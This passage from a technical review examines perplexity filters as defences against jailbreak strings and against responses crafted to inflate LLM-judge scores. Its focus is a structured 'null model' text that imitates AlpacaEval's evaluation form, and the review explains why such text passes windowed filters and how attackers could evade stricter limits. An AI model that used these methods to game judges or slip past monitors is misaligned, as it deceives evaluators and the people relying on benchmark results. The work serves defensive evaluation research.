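| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The threshold of 1,000 was close to 997, which Alon and Kamfonas found to be the best for a plain filter. The classifier's 27 misses on the test data were the 4 machine-made attacks and 23 human-written jailbreaks mentioned earlier. It caught 355 attacks, so its score of 94.2% implies only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts.

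The classifier therefore solved the false-positive problem for this mixture of prompts, but it relied on the typical length and perplexity of a GCG attack. A shorter string, or one hidden in a long document where it hardly affects the overall perplexity, might not fit that pattern. Like Jain and colleagues, Alon and Kamfonas tested only one search method, and they ran it with its default settings.

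Later work has found the same failure on human-written jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of jailbreak attempts in fluent language. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 of the attempts had succeeded. The paper describes this as a mistake in deployment, not in design, because the detector was built for a different kind of attack.

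NVIDIA's software includes a second rule that divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags high values, which come from long, predictable prompts. Many human-written jailbreaks are long and predictable, often because they set out an elaborate role or scenario. NVIDIA reports that, at the default setting, the rule caught 31% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of other prompts. Many of the false positives resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a chatbot, which also tend to be long and fluent.

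### Code, mathematics and other languages

Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for short prompts with code, mathematics or foreign words, which suggests that some users get more false positives than others. NVIDIA warns that both of its rules will produce significantly more false positives on code and non-English text. According to Shi and colleagues, there may be no single threshold and window length that suits every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity.

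The scoring model is part of the reason. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, so it predicts English much better than Thai or Finnish. A model trained on many languages would reduce this difference, but probably not remove it for languages with little training data.

Some ordinary text is unpredictable for any model. For example, a password-reset link may contain a long code of random letters and digits, so that nobody can guess it. Each character has 62 possible values, counting capital letters separately. If each token covers two characters, it has 62 × 62 = 3,844 equally likely values. No scoring model can, on average, achieve a perplexity below 3,844 on such tokens, which is higher than the perplexity of many attack prompts.

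Short windows make this problem worse. In a long email, a 20-token reset code has little effect on overall perplexity, but it can fill two 10-token windows. The windowed filter reacts to the code as it does to an optimised string, because both are short stretches that the surrounding text does not help predict.

A service could set separate thresholds for different kinds of text, as Wenzek and colleagues did for different languages when they sorted web pages. It could also remove web addresses and code blocks before scoring. Both measures reduce false positives, but they also give attackers places to hide a string. If the threshold for code were looser, for instance, an attacker could disguise an optimised string as a line of code.

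### Short phrases that raise a judge's score

The attacks described so far were meant to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, used perplexity to try to detect attacks on judge models. For the attack, they searched for a phrase of a few English words that would raise the judge's score when added to the end of any response. They built it one word at a time, always choosing the word that raised the average score most.

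The phrases worked well on FlanT5-xl, the small model used to find them. When it rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, a four-word phrase raised the average overall score from 3.73 to 4.74. For replies in a conversation, it rose from 2.93 to 4.63. Some phrases also raised the scores given by larger models, including GPT-3.5, although the effect varied with the task.

To detect the phrases, Raina and colleagues computed the perplexity of each response with Mistral-7B, an openly available model. Half of the responses had a phrase attached. They reported F1 scores, which give equal weight to precision (the share of flagged texts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks flagged). The best F1 scores for eight phrases ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82, and they called perplexity fairly effective.

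That assessment seems generous. When half of the texts are attacks, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 score of 0.67. For the phrase with the lowest score, the filter caught 98.8% of the attacks but also flagged about 85% of the unaltered responses, so its precision was only 53.9%. Even for the phrase easiest to detect, it caught 85.1% of the attacks and flagged about 23% of the unaltered responses. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each phrase using the same texts they tested the filter on.

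Dilution probably explains much of the difference from the results on GCG strings. Suppose a 60-token response contains a four-token phrase at 9 nats per token, and the other tokens average 3 nats. The phrase raises the perplexity of the whole response only from 20 to 30, which is well within the normal variation between responses. A 10-token window containing the phrase would have a perplexity of about 220. Raina and colleagues did not test a windowed filter, so it is unclear how much it would have improved detection.

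They considered changing the judging method a better defence. When FlanT5-xl compared two responses instead of scoring them one at a time, a four-word phrase raised the average preference for the altered response from 50% to between 51% and 57%. In a comparison, the phrase has to work against whatever response it is paired with, so an effective one is harder to find. AlpacaEval 2.0 also compares responses in pairs, but this did not protect it from a fixed text that resembled the judge's evaluation form.

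## The test on structured benchmark responses

Zheng and colleagues first tried to raise a null model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by simple persuasion. They used ChatGPT to write short texts in ordinary English, and their paper lists sixteen. Two tell the judge which label to choose, and the others claim the response meets the evaluation criteria or deserves a high rating. Such texts had win rates below 1% with GPT-4-1106-Preview, the benchmark's standard judge.

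A structured response, laid out like the judge's own evaluation form, did far better. Because the judge receives the responses and its assessment task as one block of text, it can treat an imitation form inside a response as part of the real one. Zheng and colleagues think that GPT-4 then assesses the comparison in the imitation form instead of the real comparison. They wrote the structured response by hand and assumed that a cheater could query the judge but not see its parameters or the benchmark's instructions.

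They made a second version by putting a string, optimised by automated search, in front of the structured response. The search used a public set of instructions from another source.

### Win rates

Besides the plain and length-controlled win rates, the benchmark reports a discrete win rate, which counts each comparison as simply won or lost.

| Submission | Length-controlled | Plain | Discrete |
|---|---|---|---|
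| Structured response, simplest version | 16.9% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Structured response, intermediate version | 38.8% | 18.3% | 17.4% |
| Structured response, full version | 76.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% |
| Full version with optimised prefix | 86.5% | 76.9% | 84.0% |
| Best verified model before October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| Best community submission before October 2024 | 78.5% | 77.6% | 79.5% |

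The structured response won 64.2% of its comparisons, or about 517 of 805, not 76.8%. The 76.8% figure is its score after a length correction, which raised it from 59.5% because the text is short. Such a correction makes sense for a chatbot that could have written more, but a null model's text doesn't answer the prompt at all. The correction nearly tripled the score of the simplest version. Zheng and colleagues conclude that AlpacaEval 2.0 can still be manipulated through length.

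Even without the correction, the structured response scored above the 50% that the reference model gets against itself, and above the best verified model.

The structured response's layout mattered more than automated search. An optimised string without the imitation layout was ineffective against GPT-4, and an adaptation of Raina and colleagues' phrase search had a win rate of 0.0%. Raina and colleagues had added their phrases to real responses, but this test had no answer for a phrase to improve.

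Zheng and colleagues wrote separate texts for two other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard-Auto, which also compares responses in pairs, the plain structured text had a win rate of 67.2%. On MT-Bench, where the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, it averaged 7.75. Optimised prefixes raised these results to 83.0% and 9.55, slightly above the best verified model on the first benchmark (82.6%) and well above it on the second (8.96). The paper reports no perplexity for any of these texts, so the filter test covers only AlpacaEval 2.0.

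### The filter and the result

Zheng and colleagues used a windowed perplexity filter with the following design:

- **Scoring model:** GPT-2, as in the work of Alon and Kamfonas.
- **Window:** 32 tokens.
- **Threshold:** the highest perplexity found in the ordinary responses of GPT-4-1106-Preview, the benchmark's reference model.

They chose this threshold so that the filter would pass every response from the reference model. The structured response also fell below the threshold, so its three win rates stayed at 76.8%, 59.5% and 64.2%. Two other defences in the same table, Self-Reminder and SmoothLLM, did lower the win rate.

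The exact match in win rate amounts to a single observation of the filter. The null model's text has the same perplexity every time, so the filter must make the same decision for all 805 instructions. If a rejected response counts as a loss, the win rate could only have stayed the same or fallen to zero. The 805 comparisons are much more informative about the judge.

The filter missed the only manipulated text in Zheng and colleagues' table. They write that it "fails to consistently identify adversarial outputs", which suggests a miss rate measured over many such texts.

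### Ordinary responses in the figure

The paper illustrates the result with a figure that plots, for comparison, the windowed perplexity of ordinary responses from GPT-4 Preview, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-Chat 7B. The structured response, which none of these models wrote, is a fixed text with a single perplexity, so it appears as a dashed line across all three rows. A second line marks the version with the optimised prefix.

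GPT-4-1106-Preview adds to the confusion because it has several roles in the test.

| Model or person | Role in the filter test |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Computes the perplexities |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | Judges the comparisons, supplies the reference responses and, through them, sets the threshold |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | Supply further ordinary responses for the figure |
| Zheng and colleagues | Wrote the structured response |

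The rows for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat are relevant to how often the filter would flag honest entries. The threshold is set so that none of GPT-4's reference responses are flagged, but a benchmark mostly evaluates other models, whose ordinary responses could exceed it. The paper does not give a false-positive rate for GPT-3.5 or LLaMA-2-Chat.

The version with the optimised prefix had the higher win rate, 86.5%, but the table of defences has no row for it, and the paper's discussion of the filter cites only the plain structured response. Perplexity filters are best at catching optimised strings like this prefix, so this version might well exceed the threshold. That depends on whether its line in the figure is above the highest-scoring GPT-4 response, but the paper gives neither value as a number, and small differences are hard to read on the figure's logarithmic axis. The plain version's result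 therefore does not show that the version with the 86.5% win rate passes the filter.

### The permissive threshold

Like the threshold that Jain and colleagues used, this one depends on a single text. If GPT-4's 805 responses average 400 tokens, they contain about 10,000 separate 32-token windows, and the least predictable window determines the threshold. That window could come from a list of chemical names or a passage in a language that GPT-2 predicts badly.

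By the formula given earlier, a new response from the same source has a 1 in 806 chance, or about 0.12%, of exceeding the maximum, which is a very low false-positive rate. Shi and colleagues instead chose a false-positive rate first and set their threshold to match. On AlpacaEval, a 1% rate would flag about eight of the 805 reference responses. Zheng and colleagues call their own threshold high but do not report results at lower ones.

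For a fixed text, the share of ordinary responses with a higher windowed perplexity than the structured response would be enough to fill this gap. The published result is compatible with a share of either 0.5% or 40%. At 0.5%, a slightly stricter filter would catch the text while rejecting few ordinary responses, and the test would mainly show that the threshold was badly chosen. At 40%, no usable threshold would catch the text, and the problem would lie with perplexity itself.

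A benchmark could also use a stricter threshold than a chatbot service can, because it can examine all 805 responses of an entry together. With a false-positive rate of 10%, an honest model would have about 80 responses flagged, while a null model would have either none or all 805 flagged. The requirement that no reference response be flagged therefore limits false positives much more than a benchmark needs, and it favours the attacker.

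Anyone could still calculate the missing number. OpenAI has retired the judge, but computing perplexity requires only GPT-2, the reference responses and the structured text, all of which are public.

### The window length

Zheng and colleagues say that Jain and colleagues suggested a 32-token window, but Jain and colleagues used a 10-token window and tried none longer than 20.

The difference could matter because a longer window dilutes a short unpredictable stretch. A 10-token window would probably have given the structured response a higher score.

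A shorter window would not necessarily have caught the text, however, because shorter windows also raise the highest perplexity found in ordinary responses, and therefore the threshold. The outcome depends on whether the least predictable tokens are closer together in the structured response than in the most extreme GPT-4 response. The test therefore does not show whether the filter would have missed the text with the window length that Jain and colleagues recommended.

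### Results with other judges

The plain structured response worked well only with GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 and four openly available models as judges. They searched for a new prefix against each open model, but reused the prefix found for GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The last column of the table gives the score of a real chatbot, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the same judge.

| Judge | Structured response | With optimised prefix | GPT-3.5 Turbo's ordinary responses |
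|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 76.8% | 86.5% | not given |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 13.5% | 0.4% | not given |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.9% | 95.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.4% | 95.1% | 30.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.7% | 99.9% | 57.8% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 0.1% | 95.3% | 43.9% |

*All figures are length-controlled win rates.*

The filter's decision is the same for every judge, because it depends on the perplexity GPT-2 gives the text. But a text that passes the filter and then loses nearly every comparison does little damage. With the four open judges, almost all the success came from the optimised prefix, and the paper does not report whether a filter would catch texts that include it. The evidence that a text can both pass the filter and win most comparisons comes from one text and one judge.

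Zheng and colleagues suggest that judges that follow instructions better are more vulnerable, because they are also more likely to act on instructions inside a response. Among four OpenAI models used as judges, the structured response did better with those whose own AlpacaEval 2.0 scores were higher. The researchers used these scores to measure instruction-following.

The Llama results fit this explanation less well. Llama-3-70B-Instruct agreed with the human majority preference 68.8% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4 at 69.2%, yet it gave the structured response a win rate of only 0.4%, lower than the smaller Llama model did. When the structured response came first, the larger model responded to it more than the smaller one did. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that size may increase vulnerability, but the overall win rates suggest the opposite. Another possible explanation is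 that the text suited GPT-4, the judge it was designed for.

### The maintainers' response

Xiaosen Zheng submitted a request on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (xszheng2020, 2024), for a place on the public leaderboard on behalf of his team. Yann Dubois, one of the benchmark's maintainers and the first author of the paper on length control, was hesitant at first. He replied by asking whether the researchers had trained the text on AlpacaEval's own instructions. He wrote that he would not normally accept such an entry, but he saw value in telling people about potential problems.

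The researchers replied that they had not used the benchmark's instructions and proposed marking the entry as a test of the benchmark's security. Dubois accepted it on October 23, 2024, on the condition that the entry's name include the word "adversarial" and that the fixed text be published alongside the entry. The discussion does not mention a perplexity filter or any change to the judge or its evaluation form.

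The listed entry is the version with the optimised prefix. Its length-controlled win rate of 86.46% is the highest in the official results file, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the software company Klu. The best community submission not labelled adversarial has a rate of 78.54%.

Publication of the text may complicate repeating the test with newer models. A model trained since 2024 may have seen the text, which would make it easier to predict and so lower its perplexity. A recent judge model might also have learned to recognise it. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its scores would not change.

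### Later tests on newer judges

The later evidence is mostly indirect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on a range of judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. One attack was a search method taken from Zheng and colleagues. A chart shows its results for four judges on a translation task, but the text gives no separate number for it and no result against GPT-5.

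Other attacks did affect the newer judges. In 82.8% of cases, averaged over seven attacks, GPT-5 raised the score of a poor response by more than any change in its quality justified. GPT-4o did so in 71.3% of cases. The increases were usually small, averaging about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale for GPT-5. The structured response had a much larger effect on GPT-4, making it prefer an empty text to full answers in most comparisons.

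Li and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on the judge's evaluation form. One of their attacks, roughly similar to the structured response, inserts text suggesting that the task has already ended. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded in 0%, 6.7% or 73.3% of pairwise comparisons, depending on which of three widely used forms the judge received. A result from one form and one judge, like that of Zheng and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence about other combinations.

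Their test of perplexity filters had nearly the opposite result to the AlpacaEval test. Without a defence, attacks on the translation task succeeded about 60% of the time. A windowed filter reduced this to 21.7% but accepted only 40% of ordinary inputs. The plain filter reduced it to 27.7% and accepted 43%. Acceptance varied widely across the six translation directions, which included Chinese and Yoruba as target languages. The filters may have rejected some ordinary inputs because the scoring model predicts those languages badly. The windows were five sentences long, so they would have diluted a short attack much more than 32-token windows do.

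Zheng and colleagues chose a threshold at which the filter accepted every reference response but missed the manipulated text. Li and colleagues used a filter that rejected most ordinary inputs, yet about a fifth of attacks still succeeded. The attacks, texts and windows all differed between the two tests, so the results can't be combined to estimate how many attacks a filter would miss at a given false-positive rate.

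## Why structured text scores as natural

The structured response passed the windowed filter because GPT-2 found none of its 32-token windows as hard to predict as the hardest window in GPT-4's ordinary responses. A four-step argument explains how a text so unlike a normal answer could score that low:

1. The filter flags a text only if some window has a perplexity above the threshold.
2. Headings, brackets, field names and stock instructions are fairly predictable, and more so on their second appearance, because language models copy patterns from earlier in a text.
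3. Ordinary responses contain code, tables and rare words, which push up a threshold set at their maximum.
4. The harm comes from how the judge interprets the text, and perplexity does not measure that.

Zheng and colleagues published no token-by-token breakdown of the response's perplexity. The explanation is therefore an inference from how language models treat similar text.

### A window made mostly of layout

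Suppose a 32-token window contains 20 layout tokens, such as brackets, quotation marks and field names, and 12 content tokens with a surprisal of 5 nats each. The window's perplexity then depends on how well the scoring model predicts the layout. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

| Layout tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Average (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repeated, 0.3 nats each | 66 | 2.06 | 8 |
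| Half repeated, half new | 103 | 3.22 | 25 |
| All new, 4 nats each | 140 | 4.38 | 79 |

A surprisal of 0.3 nats means the model gave the token a probability of 74%, and 4 nats means about 2%. The content tokens are equally hard to predict in all three rows, and on their own they would have a perplexity of 148.

Unpredictable tokens are harder to detect by perplexity when they are surrounded by repeated layout than by prose. If the 12 content tokens were gibberish at 9 nats each, the window's perplexity would be about 35 with repeated layout filling the rest, and about 190 with ordinary prose at 3 nats per token.

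The structured response begins with dozens of closing braces in a row. GPT-2 probably predicts all but the first few easily, just as it predicted the rows of exclamation marks that Alon and Kamfonas found in some of their prompts. The braces lower the perplexity of the whole text, but they cannot get it past a windowed filter, which uses only the window with the highest perplexity. That window probably covers the point where the braces end and the imitation form begins, because GPT-2 has not seen the judge's real form and the headings and field names are new to it. The last row of the table is a better guide to the filter's decision than the first.

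### How models copy earlier patterns

An unusual field name is hard to predict when it first appears and much easier the second time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism behind this, the induction head. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, and induction heads are those that continue repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

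It needs the help of another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of B now also holds information about A.
2. When A appears again, the induction head looks for a position with matching information, finds B there and makes B more probable as the next token.

The rule works whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised in training. The wording of an evaluation form can therefore become predictable once it has appeared in the text, even if it is rare on the web.

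Most field names are several tokens long. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) extends the definition from pairs of tokens to sequences of any length, where the model predicts the last token after seeing the others again. In the structured response, the words "model identifier" appear three times, once in a sentence and twice as a field name. The second entry in the imitation form repeats the first almost token for token.

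The main exception is the label, which changes from "M" to "m". A model that copies the first entry would predict "M" again, so this token could have a high loss. But an extra 8 nats on one token raises the perplexity of a 32-token window by only 28%.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head, which copies whole words and their meaning instead of individual tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly. Models therefore probably rely mainly on the token-level heads to repeat brackets and field names exactly.

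The evidence that induction heads help models use earlier text is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Small models made much less use of earlier text without their induction heads. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads formed at the point in training when the models suddenly got better at using earlier text. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but the same in principle.

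This research applies well here because it concerns the same kind of model that computes perplexity. The argument does not depend on the mechanism, since Holtzman and colleagues had already observed that repetition makes phrases more probable under GPT-2. However, we cannot determine from either finding whether the repeated layout in this response averages 0.3 or 1.5 nats per token.

Copying also cannot explain how the form scores the first time it appears, and that first appearance probably decides whether the text passes. Familiarity is the most likely explanation, since some of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on contain headings, bracketed data and instructions in plain English. GPT-2 would predict an unfamiliar form of this type less accurately than a news article, but much more accurately than a random string of tokens.

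### What sets the threshold

Code and tables have predictable layouts, but their contents can be hard to predict, which pushes the threshold up. In a table of chemical compounds, GPT-2 can predict the column borders but not the names. The threshold depends only on the least predictable window, so a single window with an average surprisal of 6 nats would put it at a perplexity of about 400.

The imitation form has little content of this kind. It contains a two-word instruction ("Output nothing"), two one-letter labels, two empty answers and a few sentences of plain English.

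Zheng and colleagues plot windowed perplexities on an axis labelled from 10 to 1,000, which suggests that some ordinary responses have windows in the hundreds. The exact threshold is unknown.

The higher the threshold was, the less the layout's predictability matters to the explanation. At a threshold of 400, even quite awkward prose would pass, and so would the structured response as long as it wasn't gibberish. At a threshold of 90, a window like the one in the last row of the table would pass only narrowly, and would fail if its layout were slightly less predictable. GPT-2's surprisal for each token of the response, together with the threshold, would show which case is closer to the truth.

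### How the judge interprets the form

Zheng and colleagues designed the structured response to win in either position. AlpacaEval 2.0 labels the first response "m" and the second "M". The null model's response closes the field that contains it, adds an instruction for the judge to ignore the outputs above, and starts a new form. The new form contains the instruction "Output nothing" and two entries, "M" and then "m".

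- **If the null model's text comes second**, its real label is "M". The judge finds two empty answers in the imitation form and tends to choose the first one listed, which is "M".
- **If it comes first**, its real label is "m". The reference model's answer then follows the imitation form, under the label "M". The judge concludes that "M" disobeyed the instruction to output nothing, and chooses "m".

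This is Zheng and colleagues' interpretation of the judge's behaviour, and they did not examine GPT-4's internals. If it is correct, swapping the two labels in the imitation form would make the null model lose when its text comes second. The swap would change two tokens and barely affect the perplexity.

In the original experiments, the structured response did well with GPT-4 as the judge but won almost nothing with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, although its perplexity was the same. The persuasive texts in ordinary English also won almost nothing, though they would probably pass the filter too. Perplexity would therefore not separate the text that fooled GPT-4 from the texts that did not.

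### Similar failures with images and DNA

Years earlier, image researchers had wanted to detect out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike a model's training data. An obvious method was to train a generative model on familiar images and treat any image with a low likelihood (probability under the model) as unfamiliar. A perplexity filter applies the same idea to text.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that the method could fail completely. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of subjects such as dogs, horses and trucks, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model predicted the house numbers better, averaging 2.389 bits per colour value, compared with 3.464 for new photographs from CIFAR-10. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 5 and 11.

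In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not give the CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood, so unfamiliarity alone does not raise likelihood.

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed that simpler inputs receive higher likelihoods. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. Across all their test collections, likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 also had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with compressed file size.

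They corrected for this by subtracting the compressed size from the model's total surprisal, both in bits per colour value. The model, PixelCNN++, predicts an image piece by piece from what came before, much as a language model predicts text. An image gets a suspicious score if the model has little or no advantage over a general-purpose compressor. The table shows the chance that an unfamiliar image looks more suspicious than a CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

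| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Other small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Likelihood alone identified noise perfectly but almost never identified single-colour images. Perplexity filters similarly catch gibberish but miss rows of identical marks. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes this problem as particularly likely when the new data is simpler than the training data.

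Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offered an explanation that is closer to the window example. They divided an input into background, such as the black area around a handwritten digit, and meaningful content. For a model that predicts one element at a time, the total log-likelihood is the sum of the two parts:

log p(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) + Σ (content positions) log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

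A large, easily predicted background dominates the sum. In a test with a model trained on pictures of clothing, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with the image's likelihood. Layout tokens have the same effect in the window example.

To remove the background's influence, Ren and colleagues trained a second model on inputs with some elements replaced at random, which destroyed most of the meaningful patterns but preserved general statistics. They used the ratio of the two models' likelihoods, in which the background roughly cancels out. This raised the chance of ranking an unfamiliar digit as more suspicious than a familiar piece of clothing from 0.089 to 0.994.

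They also tested DNA from bacteria, which resembles text more closely because it is a sequence of discrete symbols. Here the likelihood ranked unfamiliar sequences the right way round but separated them poorly from familiar ones, with a score of 0.626. The ratio raised the score only to 0.755.

None of the three studies tested text, so how far they carry over differs:

- **Nalisnick and colleagues' observation** applies as a warning that high likelihood does not prove familiarity. Their mathematical explanation covers only a type of image model that works differently from a language model. GPT-2 had also probably seen some structured text in training, whereas the image model had seen no house numbers.
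- **Serrà and colleagues' correction** could use a text compressor, as they point out. But the link between simplicity and likelihood is probably weaker in text, because a language model can also predict complex prose well if it has learned the language. A compressor would handle repeated layout well, so the correction might make the structured response look suspicious, along with honest tables and lists.
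- **Ren and colleagues' division into background and content** fits layout well, and they suggest a similar division of text into common function words and meaningful words. In the window example, leaving out the layout would raise the perplexity to 148 in every row. It would also raise the perplexity of ordinary tables and code, and therefore the threshold.

### A stricter threshold

The filter might have worked if Zheng and colleagues had set the threshold below the maximum. A threshold of 70 would catch the window with entirely new layout, which has a perplexity of 79, but not the windows at 25 and 8. Because the filter rejects a text if any window is above the threshold, catching that one window could be enough.

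Filtering by window would produce more false positives. A 400-token response has about 12 separate windows. If 1% of ordinary windows exceeded the threshold, independently, the filter would flag about 11% of ordinary responses. If 5% did, it would flag 46%. The errors would fall mostly on users who had asked for code, configuration files or tables, because a legitimate layout is also hard to predict when it first appears.

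An attacker could also spread the new layout over a longer stretch of text. In the example, a window in which half the layout is new has a perplexity of only 25. It is unknown whether GPT-4 would still accept a form altered this way.

### A stronger scoring model

GPT-2 is small and old, and a better model would predict code, rare names and foreign languages more accurately. This would lower the perplexity of the most difficult ordinary responses, and therefore the filter's threshold. The filter might then flag the structured response.

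However, a stronger model would also predict the imitation form better. If it halved the surprisal of every token, a threshold of 6 nats would fall to 3 (a perplexity of about 400 to 20). The window with new layout would fall from 4.38 nats to 2.19 (79 to about 9) and would still pass. A stronger model helps the filter only if it improves more on the most difficult ordinary text than on the form. The opposite could easily happen, since newer models are trained on far more structured data, and some may have been trained on the published structured response itself.

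Existing tests do not settle the matter. Jain and colleagues measured false-positive rates that varied widely across five scoring models, but the models were similar in size and the tests included no structured responses.

A larger model would also need more computing time per response, which would matter little for a benchmark of 805 responses but more for a busy chatbot service.

### Scoring the response with its instruction

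If the scoring model processed the instruction first, the opening of an irrelevant response would have high perplexity. A windowed filter could detect this better than a plain one, which averages over the whole response.

This would catch some off-topic prose, but probably not the structured response. Suppose that, after a question about cooking, the first closing brace has a surprisal of 10 nats, the next two have 3 and 1, and the remaining 29 tokens in the window have 0.1 each. The window's perplexity would be only about 1.7, because the predictable braces lower the average enough to hide the abrupt change of subject.

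A better measure would be how much the instruction lowers the response's perplexity. A question about bicycle tyres makes a good answer about tyres easier to predict, but it should have little effect on the perplexity of a fixed text. This comparison could catch null models in general. It would also flag legitimate responses that depend little on the question, such as standard refusals and requests for more detail. The scoring model would have to process each response twice, and the instruction would take up part of GPT-2's 1,024-token limit.

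Including the instruction would also reduce false positives on short replies that make sense only in a conversation.

A filter could also give the scoring model everything the judge receives before the response, including the real evaluation form. This would make the structured response easier to predict, because it copies whole sentences from that form. A filter that flags only high perplexity would then be even more likely to pass it. However, unusually low perplexity would be a reason for suspicion, since few honest responses repeat the judge's form.

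### Flagging text that is too predictable

A filter could flag low perplexity as well as high. The statistical argument for this is that the most probable outcome is often not a typical one. If a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about ten tails. Seeing 100 heads in a row would therefore be a reason to suspect a different coin.

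*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) presents a test based on this idea. The test compares the likelihood of new data with the likelihood the model normally gives to familiar data, and flags values that are too high as well as those that are too low. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where likelihood alone had failed.

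The equivalent for text would be a lower limit on the perplexity of any window. It would probably catch the structured response, because the closing braces should fill at least one 32-token window. It would also flag honest responses with long divider lines, repeated choruses, nearly identical lines of code or passages copied from earlier in the same response. Averaging over the whole response would reduce these errors but also weaken the evidence from the braces.

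Serrà and colleagues point out that the 2019 test works on batches of similar inputs, not on single ones. This is less of a limitation for a benchmark, which receives 805 responses from each entry. The average surprisal over 805 varied responses is about 28 times as stable as the surprisal of a single response, so the test would detect even a small departure from the normal level. But an honest chatbot that writes unusually plain or repetitive prose could also fail.

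An attacker could avoid a lower limit by breaking up the row of braces. The version with the optimised prefix already does this, because the search replaced many of the braces with other tokens, and it had a higher win rate than the original. Random tokens might push the response's perplexity above the upper limit, but the attacker could try ordinary words instead.

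## Other manipulated text that passes the filter

The AlpacaEval test used only one manipulated text, an imitation evaluation form, so the filter's failure could have been peculiar to that format. Researchers have since run perplexity filters on padded answers, invented citations, hidden instructions, role-play jailbreaks and sales talk. In most cases, the filter flagged readable manipulated text little more often than honest text, which suggests a more general weakness.

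### Six kinds of manipulated response

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a windowed filter on six kinds of response meant to raise a judge model's score. All of them answered questions from MT-Bench, and all came from Command R7B, a small model made by the company Cohere. Five kinds were finished responses with something added:

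- **Padding:** extra sentences that repeat what the answer has already said.
- **A claim of popularity:** a statement that most people would give the answer the highest rating.
- **An invented citation:** a reference to a book that does not exist.
- **A "refined" answer:** a second version of the answer, visibly presented as an improvement on the first.
- **An odd phrase:** four fixed words at the end, taken from the work of Raina and colleagues.

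The sixth kind consisted of steered responses, which Command R7B wrote under a preamble, a set of hidden instructions tuned to produce answers that the judge would score highly. Nothing was added to these responses.

The filter used 10-token windows, one starting at each token. Alazraki and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 5% of the unaltered responses. They also asked people to look for manipulated responses, and recorded the average score from the judge, Cohere's larger model Command R+.

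| Response | Filter's miss rate | Flagged by people | Judge's average score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | not applicable | 12% | 7.29 |
| Padding | 91% | 49% | 7.31 |
| Claim of popularity | 93% | 100% | 7.32 |
| Invented citation | 88% | 96% | 7.40 |
| "Refined" second answer | 66% | 95% | 7.61 |
| Odd appended phrase | 4% | 97% | 7.41 |
| Steered by a tuned preamble | 90% | 14% | 7.93 |

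A filter that flagged 5% of responses at random would have a miss rate of 95%. The miss rates for padding, popularity claims, invented citations and steered responses are only slightly better, at 88% to 93%.

Raina and colleagues scored whole responses and found appended phrases hard to separate from ordinary text. When the filter scored short windows instead, it caught 96% of the responses that contained such a phrase. The two tests used different responses, but the improvement is consistent with the dilution argument.

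The filter caught about a third of the "refined" answers. In these, a stock request to polish the text sits between the two versions, and the sudden switch from answer to request may be hard to predict.

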